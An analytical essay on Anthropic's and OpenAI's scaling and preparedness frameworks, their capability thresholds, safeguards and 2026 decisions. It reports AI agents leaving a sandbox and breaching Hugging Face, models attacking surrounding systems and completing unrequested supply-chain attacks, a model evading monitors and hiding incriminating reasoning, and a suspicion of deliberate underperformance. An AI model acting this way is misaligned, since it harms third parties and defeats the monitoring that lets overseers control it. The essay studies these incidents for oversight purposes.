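Lovely had the better case on the warning tests. Anthropic did test Opus 4 before releasing it, and that matters more for safety than the wording of an old promise. But the promise was about the order of events, and a model's results can't influence the choice of tests and passing scores if the developer makes that choice before training. Anthropic may have settled its tests internally beforehand, but its policy no longer required this and gave outsiders no way to check.

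Lovely was also right that the safeguards were missing. It is less clear whether this broke the promise, because the detailed 2023 clause named capabilities and evaluations, and only the general phrase about defining ASL-4 could be read to include safeguards. Anthropic could also have argued that it had never found that Opus 4 crossed the lower threshold and was using ASL-3 as a precaution. That defence is weak, since the 2023 deadline depended on when the tests triggered and did not require Anthropic to confirm first that the model had crossed the threshold.

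The charge that Anthropic had acted "quietly" is partly right. The company had stated the withdrawal and its reason in a public changelog, and had also discussed it in the redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked. But the changelog entry was at the end of the document, and Anthropic did not flag the change in the main version history on its website. When Lovely asked, the spokesperson pointed him to the October 2024 revision, whose changelog also omitted it.

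### What advance definitions achieve

ASL-3 is the best evidence for defining a standard early. Anthropic described it in detail in 2023, activated it 20 months later, and credits the policy with pushing it to develop its classifiers. According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, making a model resistant to jailbreaks took work from many departments with other priorities, including the teams that run the production systems, answer customers and deal with partners that host the models. The written requirement gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold them to it.

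Preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the earlier effort, and Karnofsky found its goals daunting and abstract. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that they would not need ASL-4 soon. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He concluded that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable.

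The comparison does not show whether the problem was the missing definition or the difficulty of the task, because ASL-3 was both specified and achievable, while ASL-4 was neither. For security, Karnofsky's explanation seems better. RAND had already described SL4 and SL5, so staff knew roughly what they would have to build. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. For deployment safeguards, Anthropic had no comparable outside standard for stopping a team of experts from misusing a model, so the missing definition may have been a large part of why the goal seemed abstract.

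If Anthropic had kept its promise and specified the safeguards for CBRN-4 when it activated ASL-3, its staff would have had 13 months to work on them before it released Mythos 5, the model it judged to be close to the higher weapons threshold. They might not have finished, particularly on security, but they would have known which parts they could not achieve.

Defining a tier early is also supposed to keep a developer from rewriting the rules under pressure. A company that sets the boundary after seeing a model's results can place it just above that model. Writing the boundary down beforehand does not prevent this, because the company can still revise it. Anthropic published CBRN-4 in March 2025 and replaced it 11 months later, and its policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and the board approve them. But because the original was published,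 outsiders could at least compare it with the replacement.

How much protection this gives depends on whether people treat the definitions as promises. Karnofsky had always seen the first policy as something to revise, and he wanted people to judge each revision on its merits. Critics replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding and that people had made career decisions because of it. The critics had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, without giving up the if-then structure. thezvi noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had always had an escape clause, but that it had let people believe its commitments were firmer than they were.

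If everyone expects revisions, an advance definition constrains the developer less, but it still gives staff a plan and critics something to measure changes against. Other companies can also copy it. Williams and Freund count 11 others that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and they worry that some will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### When early definitions go wrong

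Anthropic's first attempt at an autonomy threshold supports the case against defining thresholds early. In 2023, the company treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, it reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted "some threshold" while it came to understand the threats better, and that the ability, at the level it first considered, would not require ASL-3. Keeping the original rule would have meant imposing costly safeguards that the company no longer thought necessary.

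Outsiders cannot tell an honest correction of this kind from a self-serving one. A developer learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when it has most to gain from deciding that the threshold was too strict. Publishing how the threshold was derived would help. If a company states the harm, the actor and the missing step behind a threshold, it can later explain which of these it got wrong and why.

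Early definitions can also be too vague to apply. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a laboratory trial the company supported could show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would visibly cross.

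This ambiguity is a reason to specify safeguards rather than rely on thresholds and tests. If tests are going to leave a developer in doubt for months, the developer needs safeguards it can apply in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

However, detailed safeguards can lead a developer to focus on the wrong protections. Karnofsky reports that ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considered the limits a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also recalls that staff disagreed about whether the safeguards had to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. A developer can avoid the first problem by letting staff choose the controls, but avoiding the second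 requires a standard that is clearer about whom the safeguards must stop.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. But leaving the safeguards undefined does not remove that incentive. A developer that must stop until it has worked out what to do may be even more reluctant to declare a crossing, because it cannot tell how long the stop would last.

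Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but later came to view it more favourably. They prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that retains commitments it will not follow. They also think the concrete goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap make its progress easier to judge than the old promise of an undefined ASL-4 did. Even so, they wanted more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for those goals. A roadmap also serves a different purpose from a safety standard. It describes what a company will work on next, but a company can make good progress on every goal and still lack the safeguards a particular model needs.

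Anthropic now states which attackers a safety argument must cover, a middle course between a full specification and none. Engineers can start work from this, because defences against a well-funded team differ from defences against a lone amateur. The approach should also stay current longer than a list of controls, and it would have settled the confusion over employees if Anthropic had applied it clearly to ASL-3. But it doesn't specify how strong the argument has to be. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", so a developer under pressure to release a model can leave the list of attackers unchanged and accept weaker evidence that its safeguards would stop them.

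## OpenAI's move from the High to the Critical cyber tier

In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra crossed the Critical threshold for cyber attack, for which the company's framework specified no safeguards. The case also produced direct evidence about models below that level, because agents running on a model that OpenAI had not designated Critical had already broken into another company's systems.

### What High and Critical require

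OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as High if it adds significantly to an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A Critical model can turn unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" into working attacks without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

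A High cyber rating brings in safeguards at different stages:

| Safeguards at High | When OpenAI must have them | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | While it develops the model | Isolated workloads, limited and logged staff access, independent audits |
| Protection against misuse | Before outside release | Refusals that resist jailbreaks, monitoring of users, access for trusted users only |
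| Protection against a model acting on its own | Before large-scale internal use | Tests of whether the model follows instructions, monitoring of its actions, limits on what it can reach |

OpenAI gives its example safeguards against misuse and misaligned models only as illustrations and sets no standard they must meet. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that a framework that doesn't specify the level of assurance is not much of a commitment.

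Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards were, and under its framework it had to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, although it would still need sufficient safeguards under the general rule. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

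### From February to September 2026

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). The first model it treated as High for cyber attack came two months later.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Rule that applied | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | High safeguards before release | A pilot of wider access for trusted cyber users |
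| August 7 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold; protect it during development if it is forecast to reach Critical | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of all Astra agents |
| August 18 | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold | The same | Stronger isolation of code that models write; monitoring of all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above |
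| September 1 | Designates Astra Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development; a halt while the standard is unspecified | Stronger refusals, stricter limits for higher-risk accounts, monitoring that can stop a customer's task |
| September 3 | Begins to release Astra | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers only |

Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) describes the February pilot. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares Astra with, was also in the High tier.

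OpenAI's August warning came late. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the previous night, after a few days of test results. It began releasing the model 27 days later. Between February and August, it had six months to write a Critical standard while it had no Critical model to contain.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra already met the requirements on August 18, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On August 28 the company restarted a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It designated Astra Critical four days later.

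OpenAI can argue that it followed the text of its framework, because by September 1 it had set out what it thought a Critical cyber model needed. The framework applies the halt only once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and requires only additional safeguards for a model that is forecast to reach it. But OpenAI also decides when a model has reached the threshold. A developer with that power can avoid the halt by finishing the standard before it designates the model Critical. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it chose the date to avoid the halt. A rule that started the halt as soon as the company could not rule out Critical would have prevented a developer from avoiding it this way.

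OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with selected organisations, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could use the model to review code for security problems but not to create exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for trusted users were to get more access later.

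### How strong the case for Critical was

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than Sol on the new test, and it also found and used two flaws that were not yet known.

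OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory, and supervised it without offering hints. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

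The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, so this evidence is inconclusive. Two laboratory successes are few, and Irregular's result is evidence against a crossing, unless "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than the definition's "hardened". OpenAI chose the higher tier despite this doubt. That counts against the idea that developers always interpret unclear results to suit themselves, but the company had already announced its suspicion publicly and built most of the safeguards, which made a crossing easier to admit than it would have been in early August.

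The difference between the two models also shows that a developer may get little warning of what its next model can do. On an internal set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its models, Sol solved one and Astra, the next model, solved ten.

### A breach from below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the model responsible as another unreleased model, separate from Astra.

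OpenAI did not give that model's tier in its statements of August 7, August 18 or September 1. The model cannot have been designated Critical, because Astra was the first to be and had no part in the breach. It may have been rated High, as Sol was, or not yet rated, since OpenAI makes its formal determination before deployment and these agents were still in testing.

If the model was in the High tier, the safeguards required for that tier did not cover the research test in which the breach happened. OpenAI required protection against misuse only for external release, and protection against misaligned models only for large-scale internal use. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every use of a model with tools.

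In the framework's entry for High cyber risk, OpenAI had warned that an autonomous model able to get past monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach) could undermine its control over every other risk. The High security standard, which applies during development, already listed workload isolation and network controls. The breach therefore resulted partly from a gap in the rules and partly from a failure of containment that the rules already called for.

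OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the High safeguards were strong enough for this model wherever they were switched on, and the tier's weakness was that it did not cover some stages. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a single incident whose course it already knew.

The August changes closed much of the gap. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using reinforcement learning and testing of models at Sol's level or above, and applies its strictest isolation to all cyber-related work, regardless of model. In effect, it has extended some of the Critical tier's development safeguards to models in the High tier. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing that the monitored models use. That is a large share, but safeguards on research avoid the best objection to building a standard for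 the top of its tier, which was that it would turn away legitimate users.

OpenAI later replayed the record of the breach through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. Under the August rules, staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false are expected to pause the activity. They would have had ample time to do so before the agents reached Hugging Face, though they might not in a faster attack.

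### Conflicting tests of unauthorised attacks

After the breach, OpenAI also tested whether its models would do something similar. It gave them the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, The Next Web reported in September 2026. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

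Both results can be right. To complete an attack, a model has to try it and be able to carry it through. If Sol tried as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often, the institute would have seen much the same figures. OpenAI had also modelled its test on an incident it was working hard to keep from recurring, and good behaviour there may not carry over to other situations. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

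The institute ran its test with the classifiers off, so the results cannot show how often an attack would get through in the released product. They matter more for training and testing, where the protections have been less complete. They are also relevant to the tier below, since a High model completed an unwanted attack in about one run in 16, though Astra's rate was much higher.

The main safeguard against such behaviour is monitoring, which OpenAI reported had become harder. When testers instructed Astra to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but any violations could be harder to detect.

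Protection against misuse improved more clearly. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, so the share that got past the refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, about a fifth of its previous level. By the earlier reasoning about residual risk, that would offset a fivefold rise in unprotected harm if nothing else changed. Actual protection could be stronger, because classifiers and account checks stop some of the requests that the model accepts, or weaker, because real attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

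### Whether the framework forced the delay

The case for the framework is that a written threshold led OpenAI to act on an uncertain result. Within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical, the company said so publicly and paused the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements. It then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and withheld the strongest cyber abilities from most users. OpenAI said this came at great cost and delayed its research. Without a defined Critical level, it would have had less reason to single out Astra for these measures.

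But the longest pauses followed incidents. OpenAI traces the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the Hugging Face breach. On September 20, with the Critical safeguards in place, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 11-day halt came closer to stopping development than anything OpenAI did when it reached the threshold that formally called for a stop.

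The charge that OpenAI wrote its Critical safeguards after the model that needed them is largely correct. OpenAI left those safeguards unspecified for 16 months. It had also expected to have a new framework before its first Critical model, but did not. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new laws and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The revision of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised in August had apparently not appeared by early December, though the company has issued guidelines for safety cases before training runs.

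By August, OpenAI already monitored internal coding agents and had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. It may also have designed better protections than it could have in 2025, because it could test them on Astra itself. The drawback of waiting was that Astra had trained without those protections up to August 7, in the phase of development in which the July breach had happened.

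Outsiders also have no independent standard for judging the result. OpenAI has published the measures it took for Astra, but the full safeguards report is internal. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advised that the safeguards were sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard in 2025, readers could now compare Astra's safeguards with what the company thought necessary before it had a product to release.

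The record therefore suggests that the framework is much better at detecting when a model reaches a new tier than at preparing OpenAI for it. OpenAI is trying to prepare earlier for its Critical biological threshold, which it judges Astra has not reached. By September it was developing four detailed scenarios and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. On November 30 it proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported. OpenAI followed the reverse order when developing Astra, crossing the Critical cyber threshold before demonstrating adequate safeguards, although it strengthened the safeguards before release.

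### New models in the Critical tier

By November 18 OpenAI had a more regular procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This was a separate judgment about one model, because a Critical rating alone does not keep a model off the market.

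Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users. Both are in the Critical tier for cyber attack. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new Astra took control of the target in 53.5 percent of attempts on the test with recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had caused the alarm in August. Sol, the cheaper, everyday model, also did considerably better than GPT-6 Astra, succeeding in 50.5 percent of attempts. Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

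In early tests, both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse and tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. It accepts that this blocks some legitimate research into software flaws. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a smaller, separately approved group.

OpenAI made these changes because its tests showed a decline. No new threshold required them. thezvi points out that there is no level above Critical to test for, so as models improve within the tier, OpenAI has to notice for itself when the safeguards it built for the first Critical model are no longer enough.

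## Anthropic's AI research threshold in November 2026

OpenAI moved a model into a higher tier after testing it, whereas Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated AI research in November 2026 even though it believed none of its models had reached it. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it to be below the threshold. The next day, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold.

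The threshold exists because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than people can build safeguards against them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help.

### From an entry-level researcher to a rate of progress

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do an entry-level researcher's job, which Opus 4.6 came close to doing, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. The new threshold kept the AI R&D-5 measure, which was compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and dropped the entry-level researcher criterion.

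Anthropic gave up little protection by dropping the lower threshold, since it must now produce Risk Reports either way. But it lost a warning that would have come well before the speed-up it was worried about. METR (2026) objected in its review of the February Risk Report that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

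Anthropic began rewording the new threshold in version 3.1, on April 2. Zinner explains that by version 3.4, the policy in force in November, there were two ways to meet it. The first is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace its whole research and engineering staff at the same cost or less. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The second is for the pace of progress to double, which Anthropic must "observe or expect".

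The pace has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

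The choice of baseline can greatly change how much AI must contribute to meet the threshold. Suppose that more money and staff alone had raised the pace to 1.4 times the 2018–2024 rate. Under the first wording, AI would have had to multiply that pace by only 1.43 to reach double the old rate. Under the present wording, AI has to double that pace, to 2.8 times the old rate. The present threshold is a better measure of what AI contributes, but it is harder to check because researchers can only guess how fast progress would be today without AI, whereas they can study how fast it was between 2018 and 2024.

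### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Anthropic distinguishes the pace of progress from the productivity of its researchers because research also needs computing power. A researcher who writes experiments twice as fast may just spend longer waiting for results. In a simple model, if computing power stays fixed and researchers' output rises by a factor of R, the pace of progress rises by a factor of Rᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1 and represents how much progress depends on research work.

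| Weight of research work (a) | Pace if output doubles | Output needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2x | about 10x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 4x |
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 2.7x |

Nobody knows the right value of a, so a measurement of output alone cannot show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the increase in a researcher's total output, of which code is only a part. In every model he used, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

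His result depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because AI can write long code with little effort. Even if he is right, doubling output raises the pace by only 40 percent when a is 0.5.

Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Mythos 5.

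If output rose 12x and the pace of progress rose 1.9x, which is METR's estimate, *a* would be only about 0.26. That is possible if computing power is the main limit on progress. More likely, staff overestimate how much AI helps them, since the 12x figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. If *a* is low, even a large further gain in output will speed up progress only modestly. If staff are overestimating, the real gain in output is smaller, but each further gain will speed up progress more.

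### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and figures for headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR published its conclusions on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5x to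 2.8x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute had kept growing, but at a steady rate, which cannot explain why progress sped up. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for most of the 0.9 added to the old pace, its contribution is between 0.45 and 0.9. This easily meets the policy's condition that AI should plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but it is uncertain whether the pace has doubled.

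METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. The index is weighted toward tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly in 2023–2025, which would make any later period look fast. If Anthropic's normal pace without AI would have been 20 percent faster than in METR's baseline period, the estimate falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

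The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, AI was taking over more research tasks, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would slow progress within a year. It added that its view of bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, so this finding is less certain than the one about past progress.

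ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this direction. METR therefore mostly measured people working faster with AI assistance. This is some distance from recursive self-improvement, but it counts towards the threshold.

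### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too. The second reason is good if the danger comes from the pace of the whole field. But it will apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold, because a convincing explanation of what speeds up research also shows others how to do it. Outsiders will therefore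 have to rely on reviewers with private access more than they do for biological or cyber thresholds, where a developer can often publish a score without revealing the method.

METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given that research tends to get harder and depends heavily on computing. On thezvi, Mowshowitz found it strange that anyone was surprised, since the companies had been describing the same trend in public. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

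METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from the figures in the private version. That is below 2, but by much less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models of July 15 had not crossed the threshold.

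### The filings and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its business and risks to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the company's first public filing to October 26 and the first amendment to November 2. Zinner compared how Anthropic described the acceleration in these two documents and in the second amendment, from November 10.

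In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also warned that AI could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to build and test safety measures.

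The system card for Mythos 5.2 followed a week later. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88x, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62x to 2.28x. It did not believe its own use of the model doubled the pace of its research, but it called this assessment uncertain. When it fitted the trend 100 times to allow for uncertainty in the data, 32 of the fits gave 2x or more.

Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling on these figures and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as past the threshold. He would be right if the 2025 policy's burden of proof applied, because a chance of roughly a third is far above the 5 percent limit in the earlier 20-to-1 example. But a fitted trend of 2x would not meet the threshold by itself, because AI must also be responsible for a substantial part of it. The figure also describes the company's whole trend, and Mythos 5.2 is only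 one contributor to that.

He also thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately made the model worse at AI research to keep it below 2x, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at such research than the released one. This is weak evidence, since developers change models before release for many reasons, and Anthropic gained little from a lower result because it declared the threshold met one day later.

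On November 10 Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic changed "may imminently meet" to "met" eight days later, but not necessarily because of new evidence. The National Law Review explains that SEC staff can ask a company to say more about a risk, and that companies also revise filings for business reasons or by their own choice. METR's report also came out during those eight days. Anthropic has not said which of these, if any, led to the change.

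### How the company can cross before any model does

In the system card, Anthropic asked whether using one model doubled the pace of its research, while in the filing it considered the whole company's pace and where it was heading.

Several models can together double the pace of research even if none of them does so alone. If each new model makes research 25 percent faster than its predecessor, three models bring the pace to 1.95 times the original and a fourth brings it to 2.4 times. A developer that looks only at what the latest model adds would see four modest improvements, none large enough to cross the threshold.

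When Anthropic judged the released model, Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold, its researchers already had a stronger one. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, while the highest estimates of acceleration include Model 4. This matters less for a misuse threshold, because the public can use only the released model. But to apply a threshold about research inside the company, Anthropic needs to assess its strongest internal model, and an assessment made at release will usually come too late.

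It is reasonable for the rule to include expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and analysts measure it as an average over the previous 12 months. They would see 1.25x after three months, 1.5x after six months, and 2x after a full year. Analysts can shorten the delay by looking for a bend in the trend, as METR did, but they still have to wait for enough new models to show one. Anthropic's published estimates illustrate the delay. Mowshowitz notes that it gave at least 1.5x in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the one for a Haiku model. The figure rose to about 1.9x once the data included the newer internal models.

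The rule's weakness is that it states no time limit or probability. A company might meet it by expecting a doubling within three months or three years, with 51 percent or 95 percent confidence. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Because it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report, outsiders cannot tell whether it made the determination early, on time or late.

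If METR is right that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, the determination may have been almost four months late. At double the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight used to. But if most of the researchers involved are right that Anthropic had not crossed by then, the determination came close to the event and may have preceded it, which would be timelier than any determination based on trends in released models could have been. The evidence does not settle which is true, but it does show that the forecast was useful mainly because it let Anthropic stop waiting for a clearer measurement, and much less as a long warning.

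For most thresholds, a developer that declares a crossing has to pay for new safeguards. This threshold carries only light duties under the current policy, and an investor might well welcome the news that a company's AI is doubling the speed of its research. Companies also face legal liability if they leave serious risks out of such a filing. Anthropic's determination is therefore weak evidence about whether it would be equally open about a threshold that required it to stop.

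### What the threshold now requires

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected a model that reached AI R&D-5 to need at least ASL-4 security and an affirmative case, but it had not worked out the details of either. The current policy lists plans.

| Subject | Expected at AI R&D-5 in 2025 | Planned at the present threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | At least ASL-4 security, against state-level attackers | Ambitious security research |
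| Models or staff acting against the company | An affirmative case | Alignment assessments that examine models' inner workings and test them under attack; a record of all critical development work |
| Misuse by customers | No separate requirement for this threshold | An internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the bug bounty programmes do |
| Evidence for outsiders | The affirmative case | Progress and findings in Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine |

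Williams and Freund describe the duty at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. A company can keep that commitment without reaching the goals, but it could meet the 2025 requirement only by having security that can stop a state-backed attacker.

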